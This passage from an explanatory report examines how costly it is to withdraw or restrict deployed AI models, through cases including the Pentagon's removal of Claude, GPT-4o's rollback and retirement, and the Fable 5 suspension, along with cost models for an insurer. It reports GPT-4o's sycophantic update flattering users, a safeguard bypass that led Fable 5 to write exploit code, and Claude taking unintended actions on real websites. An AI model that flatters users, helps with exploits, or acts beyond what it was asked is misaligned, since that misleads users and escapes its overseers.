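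No published test supports either Michael's praise for the replacements or the IT contractor's preference for Claude. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and defended the removal. He was also talking about newer versions of ChatGPT. Models improve over seven months, so users might also have preferred a newer Claude to the old one.

Another official told Vincent in September that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's unclassified AI site, which had no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the replacement models than it seems. Tools that fit poorly with the rest of a person's work can waste more time than a weaker model.

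The accounts of Maven conflict. Michael said on September 10 that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago", but sources told the BBC that people were still using Claude there in late September, a week before the end. Perhaps most of Maven had moved and a few workflows had not, or one of the accounts is wrong. Nothing published shows which. Estimates from this case of how long a deeply embedded model takes to replace therefore differ by several months, depending on which account is used.

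### What the case can't measure

Claude's errors played no part in the decision to remove it. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over limits, government customers had given only positive feedback on the model's performance, and Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities". Reliability came up only because Anthropic thought the model unfit for one use the department wanted to keep open. The case is therefore evidence about how hard it is to remove a component, not about whether an organization would remove one because it made too many mistakes.

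Nobody has published what the department and its contractors spent on the removal, or how much work they lost. The time it took may be a poor guide to how long other removals would take. The order came from the president, so staff had little choice but to comply in the end. However, many of them expected a settlement, which gave them a reason to wait.

Rival suppliers were eager to help and had models good enough to do the work. A restriction that covered all models of a certain kind would leave no such replacement. Kahn also described Claude's role in March as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent acting alone. Agents that run whole processes could be harder for organizations to replace than Claude was for the department.

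### Using several suppliers

Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because the supplier might also have fallen behind its competitors. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that by the end of August the department's unclassified site offered ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini.

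A second supplier helps in an emergency only if most of the work of switching is already done. The insurer would have to prepare in advance by writing the prompts, fine-tuning and testing that supplier's model, approving its security and signing a contract. This work costs $32,000, based on the list above. Keeping it up to date might cost another $15,000 a year, so the total over three years would be $77,000, or about $26,000 a year.

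Suppose the current model disappeared without notice and a switch from scratch took three months. Based on the clerks' results in the drill, sorting the claims by hand would cost $7.90 more per claim, or $237,000 in total. The prepared insurer avoids most of this, and has already paid the $32,000 that an unprepared one would now have to spend. The arrangement pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a loss is above roughly 10%. The true threshold is lower, because the six remaining clerks could sort only 37.5% of the claims and the insurer would have to find more clerks in a hurry.

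Better still, the insurer could send the second model a tenth of the claims all the time. Staff would get to know its errors, which would address Kahn's worry, and the insurer would notice if the model got worse. But every system using the output would have to handle two models whose scores may not mean the same thing.

Using two suppliers protects an organization less if both rent computers from the same cloud company or if their models fail on the same claims. A second supplier helps most when the first supplier's model becomes unavailable to all its customers, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026.

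### A common interface

With a common interface, the insurer's software sends each claim to an intermediate program, which translates it for whichever model is in use. The insurer can then change supplier by changing one setting. The source close to Palantir who called the swap simple probably had this in mind.

The interface covers only part of the first row in the insurer's list, since the prompts, tests and thresholds still have to fit the new model. Someone has to maintain it, and if it fails, every model behind it becomes unreachable. It also tends to limit the insurer to features that all the suppliers share. An insurer that chose its supplier for a special feature must either give up that feature or bypass the interface to use it, and bypassing it brings back the lock-in. For an organization with one model and two systems using it, the interface may not be worth the trouble.

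### Open-weight models

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the trained numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone can run a copy. The developer can't take that copy away, change it without notice or raise its price. Several companies usually offer to run the same model, and a customer can move between them without rewriting its prompts or repeating most of its tests. Second-sourcing is a similar arrangement in which a manufacturer licenses a competitor to make its product. This makes customers more willing to commit to the product, because the manufacturer can't exploit them as easily later.

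Running a copy in-house avoids a license fee, but the organization still has to pay for hardware and staff. If the insurer needed a rented server and half an engineer's time, at $10,000 a month together, each claim would cost $1.00 to process, which is twice what it pays now but still far less than the clerks cost. The cost per claim falls as volume grows, so in-house models suit large organizations best.

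The downloaded copy also stays the same unless the insurer changes it. That is an advantage if the insurer has tested it carefully, but it means that any faults remain too. If researchers find a dangerous fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The insurer would have to watch for reports of faults itself and be willing to act on them.

### Exit plans

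The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which also created the register of suppliers described earlier, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires a firm that buys a technology service for a critical or important function to have a plan for leaving the supplier. The plan must allow for the supplier's failure and for a decline in the quality of its service, so a model that starts making more errors would be a reason to use the plan.

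The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting its business or giving its customers worse service. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it from time to time. The contract must oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during an adequate transition period.

A transition period would have helped the Defense Department a lot if Anthropic had been the one to leave. The department instead gave itself six months and still overran, even though its supplier offered to help. A bank that accepts the three months in a supplier's standard contract could easily find that too short. The length of the period should be based on a trial, and the largest unknowns are usually the security approval and the systems that use the model's output.

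The act doesn't specify how thorough a test must be to count as "sufficient". A firm could decide that it's enough for managers to read the plan aloud in a meeting. The insurer could learn far more by running one day's claims, about 500, through the second supplier's model and passing the model's output to copies of all six systems that use it. The model would cost $150 at $0.30 a claim, but most of the expense would be staff time. If the fraud score's threshold was wrong for the new model, the insurer would find out while the old model was still running.

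## Withdrawing or restricting a model for every customer at once

The Defense Department's removal of Claude mainly affected one customer, which set its own deadline. When a supplier or government withdraws a model from everyone, customers can't choose the date, and they all need a replacement at once. OpenAI's GPT-4o is a useful first case because the company fully or partly withdrew it three times, with the model at a different age and different fallbacks available each time.

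### The flattering update

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024. An update that reached all users on April 25, 2025 made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. The model also fueled users' anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

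Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company had no test for sycophancy. It now thinks that several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI also uses such ratings to judge its trials with users, so the preference that distorted the training may also have made the trial look like a success, as in the feedback loops described earlier.

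OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each launch and let behavior problems, including unreliability, block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' judgment. It also promised to announce small updates, which it had not done with this one.

Customers lost very little in the rollback. Hardly anyone could have built their work around the new version in three days, and prompts written for the old version still worked with it.

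### The retirement of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, intending the new model to replace all the older ones. Users protested at once. TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had "for sure underestimated" how much users valued some features of GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 was better in most ways. On August 12 Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for paying customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. The following week, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025)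 reported a blunter admission.

Much of the protest over losing GPT-4o came from people who missed its warmth, but some had lost a tool they relied on. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model. About 13% (192) described practical dependence, such as having built the model into their work, and nearly half of those also expressed a personal attachment to it. One user called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and found that 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI. Complaints about the transition, such as short notice or a replacement that wasn't ready, formed a separate theme.

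People who join a protest don't represent all customers, so neither study can show how many organizations suffered a loss. The posts illustrate how people can depend on a model even when a better one is available. A user who had spent months adjusting prompts to GPT-4o couldn't redo that work overnight.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some customers needed more time to move their work and preferred its style. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since brought a better personality, more support for creative work and more ways to adjust their tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

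The 0.1% figure may understate the remaining dependence on GPT-4o. If it is a share of all ChatGPT users, that total includes many who couldn't choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be 500,000 people. The figure also doesn't measure how much each of them would lose.

Organizations and developers got more time than individual subscribers. The table combines dates from OpenAI's announcement, its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and its *Deprecations*, which lists models that developers can no longer use through its API.

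| Type of access | Removal | Time after announcement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT subscribers | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| Custom GPTs (assistants that customers set up themselves) at businesses and universities | April 3, 2026 | 64 days |
| The "chatgpt-4o-latest" version, through the programming interface | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
| Other GPT-4o access through the programming interface | None announced at the time | – |

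OpenAI sometimes gives developers even longer notice. In June 2026, it announced that it would shut down several image models in six months. It also lets organizations whose work relies on an older model turn it back on for a limited period, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. These arrangements help the customers most likely to have built something on a model, but they suit planned retirements and are little use when a model is already dangerous.

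### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small number of organizations that would use it to defend software. Claude Fable 5, which went to the public, was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. These included *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

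At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. It had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a customer's legal complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

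The government did not publish the order or its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

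There is a reasonable argument for acting on such a report. The two versions shared one underlying model, so anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had the abilities that Anthropic reserved for selected organizations. When someone first finds a bypass, nobody knows how far it extends, and waiting for a full investigation could give attackers time to use it. It is not known whether officials reasoned this way.

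On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a finding, nearly all new releases would stop, since no developer can make safeguards that nobody can bypass. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

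Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and found that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code exploiting the single flaw. If these results are right, the Amazon researchers had not obtained anything that attackers lacked. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the tests covered only what the researchers had elicited, not what a more persistent attacker might have. But by the time the suspension ended, nobody had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

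Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This suggests that officials had a wider concern about powerful models and had not singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Defense Department, as some people suspected. However, Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

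**The terms of the return.** Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 users get a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government early access to test future models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale that would rate a bypass by what new abilities it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover.

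Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved its return on June 26. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes relations between Anthropic and the administration at that point as a "fragile truce".

### What customers lost

All other Claude models stayed available throughout, so a customer that had switched to Fable 5 on release day could return to the model it had used before. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, could not substitute an older model, because it was evaluating the behavior of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 themselves when it lost access.

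If the insurer's sorting model had disappeared for the same period, which included 12 weekdays, the result would have depended almost entirely on the insurer's preparations. With only the six clerks from the drill, the insurer would have had about 3,600 claims waiting at the end. But if it had switched from an older model three days earlier and kept the older model's prompts and thresholds, it could have gone back within hours and lost only the new model's improvement.

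The added safeguard may harm some customers more than the shutdown did. Anthropic says this new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It planned to reduce these false alarms but didn't publish their rate. A software team that used Fable 5 for coding would be slowed down a little every day until the false alarms stopped, whereas the shutdown lasted less than three weeks.

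One customer, Legion LegalTech, claimed far greater harm. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never recover competitive ground lost during the suspension. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have covered them even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Legion also claimed a contractual right to Fable 5 and described the model as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

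The complaint's wording is weak evidence of dependence because it closely follows a legal test. Legion wanted an early order in its favor, and a company seeking one has to show that its losses can't be calculated or that they threaten its survival. LawNext's *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) describes how hard this is to prove. Alexi, another legal technology company, had lost access to legal data from its supplier Fastcase, which was already suing it in the federal court in Washington where Legion later sued. The judge refused to restore access because Alexi hadn't shown irreparable harm.

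Legion would have had difficulty too. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so any platform Legion had before June 9 must have run on something else. The Next Web reports that Legion's developers could no longer do their jobs, which is hard to reconcile with every older Claude model still being available. The claim about competition is more plausible, but any rival that used Fable 5 lost it on the same day, so only companies relying on another supplier's best model could have gained an advantage.

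Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so a court apparently never ruled on its claim of harm. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question that doesn't depend on how much Legion lost.

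### A restriction inside Anthropic

Anthropic imposed a much milder restriction on itself in October 2026. It reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Customers kept their models, so the restriction directly hindered Anthropic's own testers. There seems to be no public estimate of how much. That would depend on how well a simulated internet can replace the real one, since a model may behave differently on an imitation website. Anthropic may also have to postpone some tests.

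### Age and fallback

The four withdrawals from customers differed in both the age of the model and the quality of the fallback.

| Withdrawal | Time since release | Notice | Main fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 3 days | None | Previous version | Permanent |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | 15 months | None | GPT-5 | Back within a week for paying customers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | GPT-5.2 | Permanent in ChatGPT |
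| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | None | Older Claude models | Back after 19 days |

Customers have had less time to build on a new model than on an older one, and they usually still have whatever they used before. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, expected dependence to grow as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. They gave two early examples of quick withdrawals, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Meta's Galactica, a model for scientific writing. Few users had come to depend on either when Microsoft shut down Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up.

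The two retirements of GPT-4o complicate this pattern, because OpenAI could go through with the second even though the model was six months older. OpenAI says it had improved the replacement by then and most people had already moved. Dependence on an old model can therefore fall if customers stop building on it and have time to leave. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of age from the effects of notice and fallback, especially since OpenAI retired GPT-4o for commercial reasons and the government suspended Fable 5 over security.

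### A procedure for restricting released models

O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, wanted developers to prepare for dangers they discover only after release. Testing before release can miss a danger, and users may later find ways to make a model more capable. The researchers call the possible responses *deployment corrections* and divide them into five kinds, which a developer can combine.

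| What the developer restricts | Example | What customers keep |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Admitting only approved customers | Full service, if they are approved |
| Frequency | Capping requests per hour | The same model, for less work |
| Abilities | Filtering out dangerous answers | Everything outside the filter |
| Uses | Banning high-stakes applications | All other uses |
| The whole model | Shutting it down | Only their fallback |

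Before anything goes wrong, the developer lists the dangers it can foresee, decides which evidence would trigger which restriction, and settles who may order one, including while senior managers are asleep. It then monitors the model through repeated tests, users' reports and the news. If a serious danger appears, it alerts the authorities, judges the severity, and contains the problem before looking for a lasting fix. Afterwards it tests the repaired model, ideally with outside experts, and investigates why the developer missed the danger.

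O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and the customers who depend on their models agree on fallbacks in advance, at least where an interruption could hurt people. The customer might stay on a list of approved users, return to an earlier model, or switch to ordinary software or staff. Contracts should require customers to maintain these fallbacks and should allow the developer to restrict the model. Any promise of uninterrupted service should include exceptions for such restrictions, because a developer facing penalties for downtime might restore a dangerous model too soon. When it restricts a model, the developer should contact safety-critical customers first, and it may owe some customers refunds.

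Even approved customers may lose access. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company considers leaving the model on for them but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts. The paper also concedes that customers may ignore a contractual requirement to have a fallback, and that for some decisions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, keeping AI out may be safer than planning for its removal. The procedure is a proposal based largely on computer security practice, and the paper gives no evidence of how well it works for AI.

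In June 2026 a government ordered the withdrawal and the developer opposed it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues mostly worried that developers would hesitate to act. The government and the developer had not agreed beforehand on what evidence would justify a shutdown. Anthropic itself acknowledged that the industry had no common standard for judging a bypass, and started work on one only afterwards.

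The paper recommends fitting the restriction to the danger, which would have been difficult under an order based on nationality. If Anthropic could have verified who its users were, Americans could have kept access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need identity checks. These would intrude on everyone's privacy and wouldn't help foreign customers. An order limited to cybersecurity requests would have spared most people, since Anthropic could have sent those requests to Opus 4.8. But the Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards meant to recognize such requests, so officials had some reason to doubt that a narrower restriction would work.

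The recovery followed the procedure more closely. Anthropic fixed the reported weakness and let a US government testing center examine the new safeguards. Anthropic says the center agreed they were extremely strong. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 before the general public regained access to Fable 5, much as they would have under an approved list. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models only because the order didn't cover them.

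### Who can order a withdrawal

A supplier can usually end access under its own terms, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The legal basis for a government order is less settled in the United States. Just Security considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis for the June order. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China. Applying such a letter to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, and Legion argued that doing so exceeded the law. The suit is no longer pending, so the limits of this power remain unclear.

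A licensing system could protect dependent users, because officials can approve some customers while refusing others. But nothing published about the June order suggests that the department had to give customers notice or consider what they would lose.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases, so it would usually have far more warning than Anthropic had in June.

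Customers have no equivalent right to be heard. The AI Act lets companies that build on a model complain that its provider is breaking the rules, but does not guarantee them a transition period if the Commission withdraws the model. The EU's separate rules for financial firms address dependence by making the dependent firm responsible for having an exit plan. The authority that orders a withdrawal need not give a bank or insurer time to carry out that plan.

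A guaranteed transition period would keep a dangerous model running for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest temporary exemptions for hospitals and emergency services, which would expose fewer people to the danger. But officials would need to know in advance which organizations qualify, and those organizations would need to know that they use the model, which may be part of software they bought from someone else.

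### Why nobody can recall open weights

A supplier can withdraw Fable 5 because every request goes through computers where the supplier can refuse it. People who download an open-weight model can run it on their own computers and keep sharing it after the developer deletes its download page. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their procedure and call restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". When Meta withdrew Galactica, it took down the public demonstration, but it had also released the weights, and people who had downloaded them could keep using the model. Stolen weights would be just as hard to recover.

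A government can still act against those who run the copies. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI services use big data centers, whose owners could help trace a harmful service and shut it down. This would not stop someone running a small model on their own machine. To restrict an open model, a regulator would have to find every organization running its own copy.

Restricting one company's model also does little if other companies' models have the same abilities. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced the results in the Amazon report. Moonshot has released the weights of earlier Kimi models. The June order could not have taken those abilities away from anyone who already had a copy of a model with them.

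## Estimating the cost of a restriction and choosing when to impose it

Suppose a regulator bans models from sorting insurance claims. An insurer can't get around the ban by changing suppliers, so people have to go back to sorting the claims. The cost depends heavily on how long the insurer has been using its model.

### Withdrawal in month 1 and in month 24

In the first month, the twelve clerks are still employed and no other system uses the model's output. Returning the work to them costs the insurer only the $47,000 a month the model was saving. Suppose all twelve have left by month 24, when six systems use the model's output. The staffing office's system needs only a count of claims per department, which clerks can supply, but the other five need scores that no clerk produces.

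| Cost over the next 24 months | Withdrawal in month 1 | Withdrawal in month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost saving, at $47,000 a month | $1,128,000 | $1,128,000 |
| Hiring and training twelve clerks | – | $96,000 |
| Reworking five systems, at $40,000 each | – | $200,000 |
| Six months of delays, with 5,000 late claims a month at $10 each | – | $300,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,128,000** | **$1,724,000** |

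The one-time costs come to $596,000. Reworking a system costs far more than the $5,000 needed to adjust it to a rival's model, because the reworked system has to work without a score. The $10 is what a late claim costs the insurer itself, through things like phone calls and complaints. The six months of delays is an assumption, though the Defense Department took about seven months to replace Claude.

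Withdrawal prevents 200 misrouted claims a month, or 4,800 over 24 months. It is worthwhile for the insurer and the claimants taken together if each of those errors would have cost a claimant more than

**month 1: $1,128,000 ÷ 4,800 = $235**

**month 24: $1,724,000 ÷ 4,800 ≈ $359**

If the true harm is $300, the insurer should never have adopted the model, because claimants lose $13,000 a month more than the insurer saves. But withdrawing the model in month 24 costs $596,000, which takes about 46 months to recover at $13,000 a month. A regulator looking 24 months ahead would therefore be right to leave the model in place.

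Making the insurer pay for the harm would have a similarly weak effect at that point. A duty to pay claimants $300 for each misrouted claim would have made the clerks cheaper than the model before adoption. If the duty were introduced in month 24, it would still compensate claimants, but the insurer would bring the clerks back only if it otherwise expected to keep using the model for another 46 months.

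The result is sensitive to the one-time cost and to how long the insurer would otherwise have kept the model (the horizon). The table shows how much harm each misrouted claim must cause, on average, for withdrawal to be worthwhile.

| One-time cost | 12-month horizon | 24-month horizon | 48-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $298,000 | $359 | $297 | $266 |
| $596,000 | $483 | $359 | $297 |
| $1,192,000 | $732 | $483 | $359 |

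If the one-time cost builds up evenly, it reaches $298,000 in month 12. With a harm of $300 and a 24-month horizon, withdrawal is therefore worthwhile only for about the first year. Real costs would rise less smoothly, since a single round of layoffs can remove all the clerks.

These calculations assume that new clerks will be as accurate as the old ones and that both error rates will stay constant. They leave out interest and the harm that the withdrawal would do to claimants. The delays affect 30,000 claims, and if each late payout costs a claimant $20, the threshold in month 24 rises from $359 to $484.

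Giving notice can avoid most of that. If the regulator gives the insurer six months to hire and train clerks while the model keeps running, the $300,000 cost of delays disappears and the threshold falls to $297, so a harm of $300 is just enough to justify withdrawal. The extra six months with the model cost the insurer and claimants a net $78,000, much less than the delays would have. Immediate withdrawal is better only if each error costs claimants more than $485, or if the harm is a kind that nobody should trade against money.

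### The price of keeping some claims manual

The insurer could prepare for a withdrawal by having clerks go on sorting 10% of claims. That is 1,000 claims a month at an extra $4.70 each, or $4,700 a month and $112,800 over 24 months. Suppose this halves the one-time cost, because one or two experienced clerks can train the others and the five systems have had to accept claims without a score all along. The manual share then saves $298,000 if a withdrawal comes at the end of the 24 months. It pays for itself when the chance of that is above

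**$112,800 ÷ $298,000 ≈ 38%**

Few insurers would think a ban that likely. We also only assumed that the manual share would halve the one-time cost. If it cut that cost by a quarter instead, the chance of a ban would have to exceed 76%. Quarterly drills are cheaper, at about $15,000 a year against $56,400 for the manual share, but they don't help with the five systems.

The calculation changes when it includes claimants, because clerks misroute 20 fewer of those 1,000 claims than the model would. If each error costs a claimant $300, the manual share saves claimants $6,000 a month, more than the $4,700 it costs, even if no withdrawal happens. If the insurer picks the claims at random, just over a month of them also provides the comparison group it needs to test the model's error rate.

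### Collingridge's dilemma

The insurer's position in month 24 is an example of a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as saying that by the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole economies relied on cars.

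Collingridge attributed the rising cost to *entrenchment*. Other technologies adapt to the first one, so changing it means changing them too, as with the five systems that need the model's scores. He proposed preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He also proposed keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment, and choosing systems whose performance suffers little from error. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, also points out that Collingridge did not think it insurmountable.

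In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy identifies a gap in this advice. Flexibility costs money, and to decide how much to spend on it, a developer needs some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. According to Croy, Collingridge had ruled out this kind of prediction. The insurer has the same difficulty with its manual share, since it can't compare 38% with anything unless it can estimate the chance of a ban. Croy answers that knowledge comes in degrees. For example, people could predict the effects of electric cars in 1990 much better than those of cars in 1908. Where people know very little, he recommends developing several alternatives and making sure that some are easy to correct.

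For a component with known errors, the first half of the dilemma is weaker than Collingridge supposed. The insurer knew about the 4% before it signed the contract. It didn't know what an error costs a claimant, but it could have found out by asking the claimants whose claims its clerks were already misrouting, 200 of them a month. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, argues that regulators have coped fairly well with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, such as a new factory process that emits known pollutants. They have had more trouble when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or when its capabilities are broad and poorly defined. A late insurance payout is a familiar harm, but the effects of a general-purpose chatbot often aren't.

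### The value of being able to wait

If an action can't be undone, there is a benefit in postponing it until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this benefit in 1974 for a choice between preserving and developing a piece of wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in its simplest form. There are two periods, and development in the first is permanent. At the start of the second, the decision maker learns how much each use of the land is worth. Someone who has preserved the land can then choose the better use, while someone who has developed it can't. The *option value* of preserving it is

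**E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])**

where *P* and *D* are the second-period values of preserved and developed land, and E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The first term is what a person expects who will choose after learning the values. The second is what they expect if they have to choose now. The first can never be smaller, because information can always be ignored.

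The same reasoning applies to the insurer's choice. Suppose each error costs claimants either $50 or $400, with equal probability. At $50, the model gains the insurer and claimants together $444,000 a year, and at $400 it loses them $396,000, so the expected gain is $24,000 a year. If the insurer commits to the model for two years, the expected gain is $48,000. If it waits a year, learns the true harm and adopts the model only if that harm is $50, the expected gain is half of $444,000, or $222,000. If it waited without expecting to learn anything, the expected gain would be only $24,000. The option value is the difference between these last two figures, $198,000.

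This value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance of learning more, as the OECD notes. If the insurer could remove the model for free, it should adopt it at once, because it would earn $24,000 in the first year and could still stop afterward, for an expected total of $246,000. Waiting is better if removal costs more than $48,000, which is less than a tenth of what removal costs the insurer in month 24.

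Fisher also shows that this option value is the same as one in the theory of business investment, where a firm gains by waiting to build a factory until it knows what its product will sell for. In both theories, delay is right only if it provides new information and the gain from waiting exceeds the income lost in the meantime.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a technology that spreads through a whole economy. In its model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove harmful, which the paper calls a disaster, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone adopts the technology,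 and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

It is best for a sector to adopt when the immediate gain exceeds

**chance that the technology is harmful × rate at which disaster would strike × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck**

The chance that a new technology is harmful falls the longer it goes without a disaster, so adoption should start in the sectors where damage would be smallest and spread slowly at first, then faster. In one example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful at the start. If it is harmful, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology at that point can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of harm has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost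 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

A better technology should spread more slowly here because faster growth also makes damage grow faster, and it makes the future so valuable that a short delay matters little by comparison. The result reverses if damage is small relative to output. The 40 and 60 years also depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. They also assume irreversibility instead of documenting it, giving the example that schools may be unable to stop using chatbots even if these turn out to harm learning.

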